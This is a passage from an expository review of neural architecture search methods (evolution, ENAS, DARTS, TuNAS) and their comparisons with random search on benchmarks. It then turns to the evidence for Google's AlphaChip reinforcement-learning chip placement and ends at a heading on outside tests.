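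Evolutionary programs often remove the worst network instead of the oldest. Training is noisy, so the same architecture can score differently in two runs. When a program removes only poor performers, a network with one lucky score can stay for the whole search and leave many descendants. With removal by age, an architecture lasts only if its copies keep scoring well when retrained. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, but they tested it on a toy problem with no neural networks, where the only difficulty was a noisy score. Removal by age never did worse there, and it did better as the problem grew. In small experiments with neural networks, it gave significantly higher accuracy in four of five settings.

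The winning network, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10 with 3.2 million weights, against 3.41% for NASNet-A with 3.3 million. Real and colleagues caution that they could not ensure the two teams' training code was identical, so they also ran the reinforcement-learning search themselves, five times, and compared it with five runs of evolution that used the same code, search space and hardware. Evolution improved faster at the start, and both methods ended with similar accuracy, ahead of random search. The evolved networks needed less computation. This experiment is better evidence about the two strategies than the published scores are, and it gives no sign that the learned controller led to better final designs.

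Real and colleagues made a later version, AmoebaNet-D, partly by hand. They looked at which mutations still helped late in a run and applied more of the same kind themselves. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford contest for the lowest cost of training to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet. Its training cost $49.30, 16% less than that of the runner-up, a ResNet trained on the same hardware.

### Sharing the weights

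In all of these searches, the program trained each candidate network, recorded its accuracy and discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights and reuses them across candidates. Each candidate is part of one large network that contains every permitted operation at every position, and candidates with the same operation at the same position share its weights.

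ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it trains the shared weights for one pass through the training images while the controller stays fixed and draws an architecture for each batch. In the second, it keeps the shared weights fixed and trains the controller with REINFORCE for about 2,000 steps. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on a batch of validation images, so scoring a candidate requires running only one batch through it. At the end, the controller draws several architectures, and the one with the best score is retrained from scratch. The search took 11.5 hours on one GPU, and the resulting network had an error of 3.54%.

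The shared weights are a proxy, however. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques (2019)* points out that they keep any single architecture from performing at its best, because they have to serve all the others too. If this hurts some architectures more than others, the controller will learn from a wrong ranking. Pham and colleagues report that randomly changing several connections in their cells raised the error by 2.1 points. This is evidence that the search found a design better than its near neighbours, though there might still be a better one elsewhere in the search space.

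### Turning the choice into a mixture

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without the controller. At each connection in a cell, DARTS runs all the candidate operations and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions. Each operation o has a score α, and a function called softmax converts the scores into proportions:

proportion of o = exp(α of o) ÷ sum of exp(α) over all operations at that connection.

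If three operations have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 1, and their proportions are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A small change in a score causes a small change in the output, so the program can use gradients to improve the architecture much as it improves the weights. A DARTS cell has 14 possible connections with eight options each, including "zero", which means no connection, so the normal cell and the reduction cell have 112 scores each. All the scores start at 0, which gives every operation an equal share.

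DARTS faces the same nested problem as other searches, with the scores α in place of the architecture a. Training the weights fully before each change to α would take far too long, so DARTS takes a single training step of size ξ and treats the result as if it were the fully trained weights. It changes the scores in the direction that reduces the validation error after that step,

L_val(w − ξ ∇w L_train(w, α), α),

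then updates the weights on the training pictures, and repeats.

Liu and colleagues show why the look-ahead step matters with an example that has one score, α, and one weight, w. The training loss is (w − α)², and the validation loss is αw − 2α + 1. Full training makes w equal to α, which turns the validation loss into (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. If the program treats w as fixed when it updates α, the slope of the validation loss is w − 2, so it keeps raising α until w reaches 2. It settles at α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. If it looks ahead by one step with ξ = 0.5, that step takes w to α, and the program finds α = 1. In a real network, one step covers only a small part of the distance, but it still seemed to help: the error on CIFAR-10 was 2.76% with the look-ahead and 3.00% without it.

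DARTS also needs separate images for the scores and the weights, so Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set in half. When they fitted both on all the images, two variants had errors of 3.56% and 4.16%. They suspect the scores had overfitted the training data, making the architecture too closely suited to those particular images.

When the search ends, the program turns the mixture into an ordinary network. At each connection it keeps only the strongest operation other than "zero", and each node in the cell keeps its two strongest connections, so 8 of the 14 remain. In the example with scores 1, 0 and 0, this rounding keeps the first operation at full strength and discards 42% of the mixture. The search improves the mixture, but the network that remains after rounding may not perform well even if the mixture did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest sharpening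 the proportions gradually during the search, so that less is lost at the end.

They then discard the weights from the search, build a larger network with 20 of the new cells instead of the 8 used in the search, and train it from scratch. One search takes a day on one GPU. They ran four searches, trained each resulting cell briefly, and picked the one with the highest validation accuracy.

### The fall in search cost

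The table gives the computation each method's search used and the method's error on CIFAR-10. Cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random square of each picture, lowers the error considerably. The last column shows the best hand-designed network that the architecture-search papers of the time listed. From 2017 on, this is Shake-Shake, a network with parallel branches that are mixed in random proportions during training.

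| Method | Year | GPU-days | Weights (millions) | Error (%) | Error with cutout (%) | Best hand-designed rival (error, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 2016 | 16,800–22,400 | 37.4 | 3.65 | – | DenseNet-BC: 3.46 |
| NASNet-A | 2017 | 1,350–2,000 | 3.3 | 3.41 | 2.65 | Shake-Shake: 2.86; with cutout 2.56 |
| NASNet-A, enlarged | 2017 | same search | 27.6 | 2.97 | 2.40 | same |
| AmoebaNet-A | 2018 | 3,150 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.12 | same |
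| ENAS | 2018 | 0.45 | 4.6 | 3.54 | 2.89 | same |
| DARTS | 2018 | 4 | 3.3 | – | 2.76 | same |

The ranges reflect disagreement among the papers. Zoph and colleagues give the upper end of the range for the 2016 search. They report that their own NASNet search used 500 GPUs for 4 days, while Pham and colleagues put it at 450 GPUs for 3 to 4 days. A footnote by Zoph and colleagues labels the totals for both searches "GPU-hours", but they are GPU-days. The figure for AmoebaNet-A with cutout comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained that cell.

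A GPU-day also represents more computation on a faster chip. The 2016 search ran on NVIDIA's K40 and NASNet's on the newer P100, which according to Real and colleagues can be twice as fast. Faster chips could account for a factor of about two in the elevenfold drop between those two searches. They can't explain much of the later drop, since ENAS used about one seven-thousandth of AmoebaNet's GPU-days.

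All the figures in the table leave out some of the computation needed to produce a network. DARTS needed another GPU-day to choose among its four cells and 1.5 more to train the final network. NASNet's developers trained 250 finalists after their search. If each took 1.5 GPU-days, as a final DARTS network did, that would add 375 GPU-days. The table also omits the preliminary experiments that shaped the search spaces, although every later search in it benefited from those done for NASNet.

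### What a developer's benchmark result can show

In DARTS, a program found a cell in a few days on one GPU, and that cell, trained in a particular way, gives a very accurate classifier, with an error of 2.76%. It is harder to tell whether the low error is due to the search, because the developers also chose the training recipe, the size of the network and the search space.

The training recipe has a large effect on error. Cutout alone lowered NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a bigger change than any difference between the searched cells in the table. Results for the same cell also varied between laboratories, even when both used cutout. NASNet-A's developers reported an error of 2.65%, while Liu and colleagues got 2.83% when they trained a slightly smaller version with their own code. DARTS, at 2.76%, falls between the two, so whether it beats NASNet-A depends on which of these results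 it is compared with.

The language results changed even more. Zoph and Le's cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, beating networks built from LSTM cells, a hand-designed type dating from 1997. Within about a year, other researchers reached 59.5 with an ordinary LSTM network by tuning its training, using fewer than half as many weights as Zoph and Le's network. ENAS's developers reported 55.8 for their recurrent cell, but Liu and colleagues measured 63.1 with the released ENAS code and 58.6 with their own training setup.

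A competing network's score also depends on its training recipe. In NASNet's results for small networks on ImageNet, the hand-designed ShuffleNet has an error of 29.1%, 3.1 points worse than NASNet. Liu and colleagues list a ShuffleNet with the same number of weights and the same amount of computation at 26.3%, which reduces NASNet's lead to 0.3 points and puts ShuffleNet slightly ahead of the DARTS cell, at 26.7%. The evidence for NASNet is stronger for large networks, where Real and colleagues estimate that ScheduledDropPath adds only 0.3 points on ImageNet, a quarter of NASNet's published lead.

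Network size matters in a similar way. AmoebaNet-A set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9% after its developers enlarged it to 469 million weights, but at 87 million it had scored 82.8%, almost the same as NASNet-A. It is fairer to compare networks of similar size, as Zoph and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results allow. At about 3 million weights, NASNet-A's error was 3.41% and that of the hand-designed Shake-Shake was 3.55%. At about 27 million, Shake-Shake had the lower error without cutout (2.86% against 2.97%), and NASNet-A had the lower error with it (2.40% against 2.56%). These gaps are small, since 0.11 points is 11 of the 10,000 test pictures and the sampling error of a single 3% score is about 0.17 points. Matching good hand-designed networks on this benchmark was an achievement for a program, but the searches had not clearly surpassed them.

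The effect of the search space is the hardest of the three to separate from that of the search, because every candidate benefits from it. NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS and DARTS all used similar cells, with operations that people had chosen because they worked. Even a poor search strategy might find a good network in such a space, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random search was competitive in their search space.

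## Neural architecture search against random choice

Li and Talwalkar (2019) point out in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that early comparisons with random search tried only a few random networks. Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with one random network. Liu and colleagues had compared DARTS with the best of 24 random networks on CIFAR-10 and the best of 8 on Penn Treebank. Starting in 2019, several groups repeated the comparison more carefully.

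### What random draws can reach

The chance that n random draws include at least one network from the best 1% of a space is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance that at least one of n randomly drawn networks ranks in the top 1% of its search space is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 draws and 95% for 300. This chance does not depend on the size of the space, so 300 draws are as likely to succeed among 10^18 networks as among 15,625. Training 300 networks on CIFAR-10 at four GPU-hours each takes 50 GPU-days, about one-sixtieth of what the AmoebaNet search used.

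The formula predicts how a network will rank within the search space, not how accurate it will be. If the best network is barely better than the rest of the top 1%, a cleverer strategy can gain almost nothing over random search. If it is much better, random search is a poor way to find it, because a 95% chance of drawing the best network in a million takes about three million draws. The formula also assumes that the program can identify the best network it draws, which is hard when training is noisy.

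### Random search with a full budget

Li and Talwalkar ran two versions of random search in the DARTS search space. One version stops training poor networks early. It trains every network for one epoch, the best quarter of them for up to four epochs, the best quarter of those for up to sixteen, and so on up to 300. If it starts with 256 networks, it needs a total of about 1,000 epochs to train one of them for 256 epochs. Training all 256 for that long would take 65,536.

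The other version shares weights, as ENAS does, but has no controller. Each batch of training pictures updates the weights of one randomly drawn network. When training ends, the program uses the shared weights to score thousands of random networks and keeps the best one.

| Method | GPU-days (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78 | 55.9 |
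| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85 | 55.5 |

The CIFAR-10 errors are averages over ten training runs of the final network. Random search with early stopping evaluated more than 700 networks on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on Penn Treebank. It came much closer to DARTS than Liu and colleagues' earlier random baseline, which had an error of 3.29%.

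The table makes random search with shared weights look a little better than it is. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole CIFAR-10 search with other random seeds, six runs gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, with an average of 2.92%. A second run on Penn Treebank gave 56.5 instead of 55.5. They also tuned the method. Its first four trials, with the settings that DARTS used, produced networks with an average error of 3.45%. A longer search with a larger shared network lowered the average to 3.03%, compared with 2.94% for the four trials of DARTS. For both methods they chose among trials by test error, which makes the winners look slightly better than they are. Their claim that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS is weak on CIFAR-10, because it relies on the best of ten training runs (2.85% against a published 2.89%), and the average was 3.03%. DARTS was probably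 better on images, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point.

They also found that the final choice among the four DARTS cells depends partly on luck. In their rerun, the cell that ranked first after 100 epochs came last after 600, and the cell that finished first had been third. None of twelve papers on new search methods at leading conferences in 2018 and 2019 supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. All twelve omitted the random seeds, and several had released no code.

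### One random network as the baseline

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even simpler baseline. They tested ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which trains a model to predict a network's accuracy from its description. They ran each method ten times, drew ten networks at random from the same space, and trained all the resulting networks in the same way. The random networks were chosen without any search, so their average performance estimates the average of the space.

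On Penn Treebank, the random networks had an average perplexity of 60.13, compared with 59.88 for ENAS, 60.61 for DARTS and 61.99 for NAO. The best single network in that experiment was a random one. On CIFAR-10, the average error was 3.56% for random networks, 3.38% for DARTS, 3.21% for ENAS and 3.14% for NAO. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly beats random sampling. But in their own significance tests on CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO both differ from random with p-values of 0.01 or less, although the improvements are less than half a percentage point.

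Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, extended the test to eight methods and five sets of pictures. For each method they trained eight searched and eight random networks from its own space, with its own recipe, and computed the relative improvement:

100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) ÷ random accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 the values ranged from −0.48 to 0.74, with 0.32 for DARTS and 0.01 for ENAS. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched networks did worse than the random ones. Only P-DARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets. Results varied more on the other four datasets, perhaps because the developers had tuned their methods on CIFAR-10. Eight networks on each side is a small sample for differences this size, so the ranking of the methods means little, but it is much better established that the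 gains are generally small.

### The search space's share of the credit

Yang and colleagues then drew 214 networks at random from the DARTS search space and trained each one fully with the DARTS recipe. The average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. They reported a worst score of 96.18% and a best of 97.56%, a range of 1.38 points, although they describe all the networks as lying within one percentage point.

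The published DARTS result, an error of 2.76%, is an accuracy of 97.24%, which is 0.9 standard deviations above the average random network from this space. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, one random network in five or six would do at least as well. The average random network has an error of 2.97%, lower than Zoph and Le's 3.65%, though later training techniques account for much of that difference.

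Some of the spread among the 214 networks is also due to luck. Yang and colleagues trained 32 networks twice with different random seeds and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here it was 0.48, so the two runs agreed on about 74% of the pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, about a third of the variance between networks comes from the seed.

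The training recipe affected accuracy more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks from the DARTS space with ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to one that used every technique then in use, including more filters and 1,500 epochs instead of 600. Accuracy differed by more than 3 points between the plainest and fullest recipes, while the largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

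Even the list of operations made little difference to accuracy. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately bad version of the search space, with plain convolutions up to 11 by 11 in place of the efficient ones Liu and colleagues had chosen. The distribution of accuracies moved by only 0.18 points. They infer that the fixed outer structure, in which people decided how cells connect and repeat, accounts for most of the accuracy.

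The people who designed the DARTS space had thus removed nearly all the bad networks before any search began. Even random choice does well in such a space, so most of the credit for a low error belongs to these designers and to whoever worked out the training recipe. The designers, rather than a search algorithm, did the legitimate and considerable engineering of defining a family of 10^18 networks that nearly all work well.

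### Benchmarks in which every score is known

All these experiments had to estimate how good the best network in the space might be. With a tabular benchmark, researchers don't have to estimate this, because every network in a small space has already been trained and its score published. A search program can look up a score instantly, so a researcher can repeat a search hundreds of times on a laptop.

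The first such benchmark was NAS-Bench-101, from 2019. Its cells have up to seven nodes with three possible operations, which gives 423,624 distinct networks, and its table holds the results of three training runs on CIFAR-10 for each network. NAS-Bench-201 is the space of 15,625 networks described earlier, so its best 1% is 156 networks.

The tables make good baselines easy to run. One is local search, which evaluates every network that differs from the current best in a single choice, moves to the best of these, and repeats. In NAS-Bench-201, where a network has six connections with five possible operations each, there are 24 such networks to evaluate at each step. White and colleagues report that local search is a strong competitor in small search spaces and in some large ones. They also report that reinforcement learning fell out of favour after it lost direct comparisons to evolution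 in the AmoebaNet experiments and to Bayesian optimisation on NAS-Bench-101. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick a network that is likely to score well or to improve the model.

Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101 to see where the search methods actually end up. The average network in the table has an accuracy of 90.93% and the best 95.06%, so this space has more room for a good strategy than the DARTS space. Over ten runs each, ENAS averaged 91.83%, DARTS 92.21% and NAO 92.59%. The best network that any of them found ranked about 19,500th. To compare this with chance, suppose the best network from ten searches has rank r among N. The probability that ten random draws are all worse is

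(1 − r/N)^10.

This gives 0.62 for NAO, 0.24 for DARTS and 0.07 for ENAS. Ten random networks would therefore usually have beaten the best of ten ENAS searches. (The paper prints the formula the wrong way round, but the values in its tables match the version used here.)

Yu and colleagues used an even smaller space of 32 recurrent cells and trained each cell ten times, which took around 5,000 GPU-hours. DARTS never found one of the top five in ten attempts, but this result calls for some caution because ten random draws would also miss the top five about 18% of the time.

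### How shared weights scramble the ranking

All three methods score candidates with shared weights. Yu and colleagues suspected that these scores put the networks in the wrong order. They trained shared weights on randomly drawn networks, ranked a sample of up to 200 networks by the resulting scores, and compared this ranking with the one obtained by training each network separately. On NAS-Bench-101, Kendall's tau averaged 0.441 for the smallest cells and only 0.195 for the full seven-node space. A value of 0.195 means that the shared weights order about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. For the 32 recurrent cells, the average was −0.004, about what chance would give.

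Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't score 1, since Yang and colleagues got only 0.48 when they trained the same networks twice, though the networks in their search space were much more alike. However, a Google group had reported in 2018 that shared weights could separate good networks from bad ones on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues answer that this group trained the shared weights differently, by randomly switching off paths, and checked only a small sample of networks.

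The most informative experiment changed only the evaluator, not the search strategy. Yu and colleagues rewarded the ENAS controller with the true accuracies from the table instead of the scores from shared weights, which take less compute. Its average result rose from 91.83% to 93.54%, and the probability that its best network beats ten random draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90. For NAO, that probability rose from 0.62 to 0.92. The ENAS controller was able to learn, but the shared-weight scores had steered it toward the wrong networks.

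This fits the comparison in the AmoebaNet paper, where Real and colleagues trained each candidate separately and both evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search. Li and Talwalkar object that random search in that comparison also trained each network without early stopping, although early stopping can make it orders of magnitude faster. The objection is partly fair, but evolution could have used early stopping too.

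Even with true accuracies as rewards, the best networks that NAO and ENAS found in ten runs ranked only 3,543rd and 4,610th, close to the edge of the top 1%. A single random search with 100 lookups has a 57% chance of beating the first and a 67% chance of beating the second. The best network in the table is almost a percentage point more accurate than either, so there is still room for improvement within the top 1% on this benchmark.

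In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Arber Zela and colleagues showed that DARTS also fails in several search spaces by choosing cells made largely of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. These cells perform badly after retraining, even though the mixture's validation error kept falling during the search. A common explanation is that a skip connection has no weights to train, so it helps the mixture from the start, while a convolution becomes useful only once its weights are good. Zela and colleagues found that this failure tends to come with a sharp rise in the curvature of the validation loss as a function of the operation scores. Where the loss curves steeply, rounding the mixture to one operation per connection can make the network much worse. They could mostly prevent the failure by stopping the search before the curvature rose,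 or by penalising large weights more strongly.

P-DARTS deals with skip connections more bluntly. It switches them off at random during the search, increasingly often, and keeps at most two in the final cell. This is the method that beat random sampling on all five datasets in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Its success may be partly due to the limit of two, which reflects human knowledge of what good cells look like.

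### The reply from larger spaces

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small images, a small collection of text, and search spaces where most networks are good. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that such tests provide little evidence about the problems companies use architecture search for. They add that a negative result may only mean that the methods are hard to implement and tune. The group worked mainly at Google and included Hanxiao Liu, who developed DARTS, and Quoc Le.

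Their own method, TuNAS, trains a controller with REINFORCE on scores from shared weights, much as ENAS does. It searches for ImageNet networks that run on a phone within a set time. If Q is a network's accuracy, T its estimated running time and T₀ the target, the reward is

Q + β × |T/T₀ − 1|,

where β is a negative number, so a network that misses the target by 10% loses the same amount whether it is too slow or too fast. With an earlier reward that lacked this sharp peak, Bender and colleagues typically needed seven searches to hit a target.

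They also changed how the shared weights learn. For the first quarter of the search, the controller does nothing, and the program often switches on all the operations at a position at once, though less often as time goes on. Every weight therefore gets some training before the controller starts to compare networks. In one of their search spaces, this warm-up and a similar one for the numbers of filters together account for nearly half of the gains in quality.

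For the random baseline, Bender and colleagues drew random networks within a millisecond of the target time, trained each for 90 epochs and kept the best. Training 15 to 30 networks this way takes about as much computation as one TuNAS search. They ran TuNAS five times in each of three search spaces. The table gives accuracies in percent on held-out ImageNet images. The third space has a stricter time limit (57 milliseconds instead of 84), so its accuracies are not directly comparable with the others.

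| Search space | Networks | Average random network | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Known good network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10^21 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10^28 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| MobileNetV3-like | 10^43 | 71.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

TuNAS wins in all three, beating the best of 50 random networks by 1.0, 2.1 and 1.7 points on the separate test pictures. Going from 50 random networks to 250 gained only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Li and Talwalkar had proposed measuring a search method by how much more computing random search needs to match it. TuNAS does well by that measure, because 250 random networks take roughly 8 to 17 times as much computing as one TuNAS search and still fall short. The 250 draws almost certainly include a network from the top 1%, but the percentile formula doesn't show whether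 such a network is good enough, and here it isn't good enough to match TuNAS.

TuNAS hardly improves from the first space to the second, while random search gets clearly worse. The benefit of the search is that people can leave more decisions open without losing accuracy. In the original ProxylessNAS space, the number of filters in each layer was fixed close to the values found by an earlier search that used much more computation. When Bender and colleagues replaced these values with simple doubling rules and searched again, test accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.0% or 73.5%. In the enlarged space, TuNAS chose the numbers of filters itself and reached 75.3%. A space can thus contain the results of previous searches as well as human judgment, and a later search in that space builds on both.

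The experiment has limits. TuNAS found networks that performed about as well as ones people already knew, and Bender and colleagues had built each search space around designs of that family. The experiment also doesn't isolate the controller's effect, because TuNAS shared weights between networks, while the random search trained every network separately and without early stopping. It therefore included neither of the forms of random search that need less compute, which Li and Talwalkar had tested.

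Bender and colleagues also confirm part of the criticism. With their training recipe, the hand-designed MobileNetV2 reached 73.3% accuracy on the test images, up from its published 72.0%, while MnasNet, a somewhat slower network found by automated search, stayed at 74.5%. Better training had accounted for about half of MnasNet's published lead.

White and colleagues accept both sets of results. They write that random search does surprisingly well in highly engineered spaces with a large share of strong networks, and badly in large and diverse ones. They cite TuNAS and work in which programs had to assemble learning methods from basic mathematical operations. They think sophisticated strategies may gain so little in the DARTS space because its variance is small, and they recommend random search as a baseline for every new method. They also say architecture search has overtaken the best human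 designs on many tasks. The comparisons with random search don't contradict that, since a searched network can beat every human design even if a random network from the same space would too.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled whether structured search beats random search. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, argues that under a fixed budget random search often matches or beats structured methods, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices. That argument is strongest against grid search, which tries every combination of a few preset values. If only one setting matters and the grid has three values for it, a hundred grid trials test only those three values, while a hundred random trials can test a hundred. The argument is weaker against evolutionary search, which can discover which choices matter. *One-Shot Neural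 Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) calls random search a strong baseline but reports that an evolutionary search with a deliberately varied starting population consistently beat it on validation images of diseased tissue under a microscope.

Reporting has improved in places since 2018, when many papers reported a single search. *LESS* (2026), a study of a fast evolutionary search on NAS-Bench-201, bases its main result on 24 independently seeded searches, the last eight of which were run as a replication of the first sixteen. It reports how much results vary across whole searches and keeps runs from its development phase separate.

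*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2019 experiments. A language model designs a network for a task and divides it into up to 20 slots, each with several interchangeable modules. A conventional program then searches the combinations. On six tasks, random search and regularized evolution each won three. A relative of DARTS did much worse than both on two of the tasks, though Jeong and colleagues had not tuned it.

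Jeong and colleagues also compared random search in two spaces, the language model's and einspace. Einspace builds networks from elementary operations according to a grammar, and it contains far more bad networks. On a task with tiled CIFAR-10 pictures, 1,000 random networks from einspace gave an error of 69.10%, and 160 from the language model's space gave 11.28%. The errors were 12.99% and 0.46% on a text task, and 38.54% and 33.51% on predicting the results of chess games. The search strategy was the same each time, so the difference comes from the space and the training recipe. The recipe explains only part of it. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their own best network for the tiled pictures with einspace's recipe, its error rose from 8.48% to 17.99%, still far below 69.10%.

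However, the comparison of 160 networks with 1,000 leaves out earlier trials. Before writing the search space, the language model went through up to 160 trial networks to find the one it then divided into slots.

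## Reinforcement learning for chip layout: AlphaChip and the attempts to test it

Researchers who doubt the result of an architecture search can rerun it on public image datasets. A layout search is harder to check, because the circuits usually belong to a company and the licences of commercial design tools restrict published comparisons. The best-known dispute is over a Google method later named AlphaChip. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, that reinforcement learning could place a block's macros in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable" to those of human experts. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own processors, but outside researchers have found that older programs that need less computing often do better.

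### How AlphaChip lays out a block

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. In Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips that run its AI models, a block holds up to a few hundred macros, which are mostly memories, and millions of standard cells, the small logic gates. AlphaChip decides only where the macros go:

1. Group the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, cutting as few wires as possible.
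2. Lay a grid over the block, on average about 30 cells by 30.
3. Take the macros one at a time, largest first. For each, a neural network called the policy gives every grid cell a probability. The program rules out positions that would cause an overlap or overfill a cell, and draws one of the rest.
4. When every macro has a position, spread out the clusters with a force model. Connected clusters attract each other like springs, and overlapping ones repel each other.
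5. Compute a reward for the finished layout and use it to adjust the policy.

The policy has to work on circuits that were not in its training data, so it uses a graph neural network, which can describe any block. Each macro or cluster starts with a list of numbers for its type, size and position. In each round, the network computes a new list for every connection from the two items it joins, then gives each item the average of its connections' lists. After several rounds, an item's numbers reflect its surroundings in the circuit. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network to predict the reward of 10,000 layouts of five TPU blocks, then built it into the policy.

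The reward is the negative of a cost:

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density).

The 2021 paper sets both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points a wire must connect and adds the rectangle's width and height. If the points are at (2, 3), (5, 7) and (4, 1) on the grid, the rectangle is 4 cells wide and 7 high, so the estimated wirelength is 11. To estimate congestion, the program sends every wire along a simple path and averages the congestion in the most crowded tenth of the grid. Density measures how full the grid cells are.

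This cost is a proxy, used because evaluating a layout properly is too slow. A commercial tool can take 72 hours per layout. At that rate, ten thousand evaluations in a row would take 82 years, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands. The formula does not include timing, but Mirhoseini and colleagues expect shorter wires to make the chip faster and reduce its power consumption. They acknowledge that the method works only if the proxy correlates with the real measurements.

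Unlike simulated annealing, AlphaChip can learn from other blocks before it starts on a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the policy on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours, a step called fine-tuning. Pre-training improved results as measured by the proxy. On Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, the pre-trained policy converged more than 30 hours sooner than one that started from scratch. Pre-training on 20 blocks also led to better layouts of a new block than pre-training on five or two.

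### Google's own evidence

For the main comparison, Mirhoseini and colleagues used five TPU blocks that the policy had not seen, and measured the layouts with a commercial tool. A signal that misses its deadline has negative slack. The worst negative slack is the largest single miss, and the total negative slack is the sum of all the misses. The table gives both as positive numbers, so lower is better throughout. The human layouts come from the previous TPU, whose design team had refined them over several months.

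| Block | Worst slack, human (ps) | Worst slack, AlphaChip (ps) | Total slack, human (ns) | Total slack, AlphaChip (ns) | Wire, human (m) | Wire, AlphaChip (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 84 | 47.6 | 23.3 | 51.12 | 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 | 59 | 98.1 | 170.0 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 20.74 | 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 | 52 | 17.9 | 0.7 | 29.16 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 | 68 | 97.2 | 141.0 | 37.99 | 36.59 |

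AlphaChip's worst timing miss was smaller than the human layout's in all five blocks, but its misses added up to more in three. In block 2, they added up to 73% more. Its layouts used less power in three blocks and more in two. "Comparable" is a fair description of these results, which are impressive for a program that needed hours instead of months, but they don't support a general claim of superiority.

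The paper's second comparison was with RePlAce, an academic program for analytic placement, which computes all positions together. RePlAce ran in under an hour, but its layouts of three blocks missed the limits for timing or congestion so badly that Mirhoseini and colleagues called them unusable. The researchers had not switched on RePlAce's option for optimising timing.

They also ran simulated annealing 80 times, for 18 hours each. The estimated wire length of its best layouts was 14.4% greater than AlphaChip's, and their congestion was 24.1% higher. Counting one GPU as ten ordinary processors, they calculated that annealing used 2,880 processor-hours and AlphaChip used 1,920. That figure for AlphaChip excludes pre-training, which took another 19,200 processor-hours by the same rule, though Google can pre-train once and use the result for many blocks. The first production version of AlphaChip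 also used annealing to adjust its finished layouts, which shortened their wires by a further 1%.

AlphaChip has also been used in products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the TPU v5p (September 2021), 25 in the TPU called Trillium (October 2022) and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor (March 2024). They say that AlphaChip's share of the blocks and its lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust it. Like the tape-outs credited to Synopsys's DSO.ai, these tape-outs are good evidence that the layouts are usable and probably about as good as the engineers' own, but they can't show whether annealing or a commercial placer would have done as well on the same blocks.

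A blind study from May 2020 does compare AlphaChip with commercial placers. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the Google engineer responsible ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would come up about 5% of the time, and one as uneven as 15 to 1 about once in two thousand. The design is sound, and the second result is unlikely to be luck. But Google has published neither the layouts nor the measurements, and the licences prevent it from naming the tools.

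### The first outside test and Google's objections

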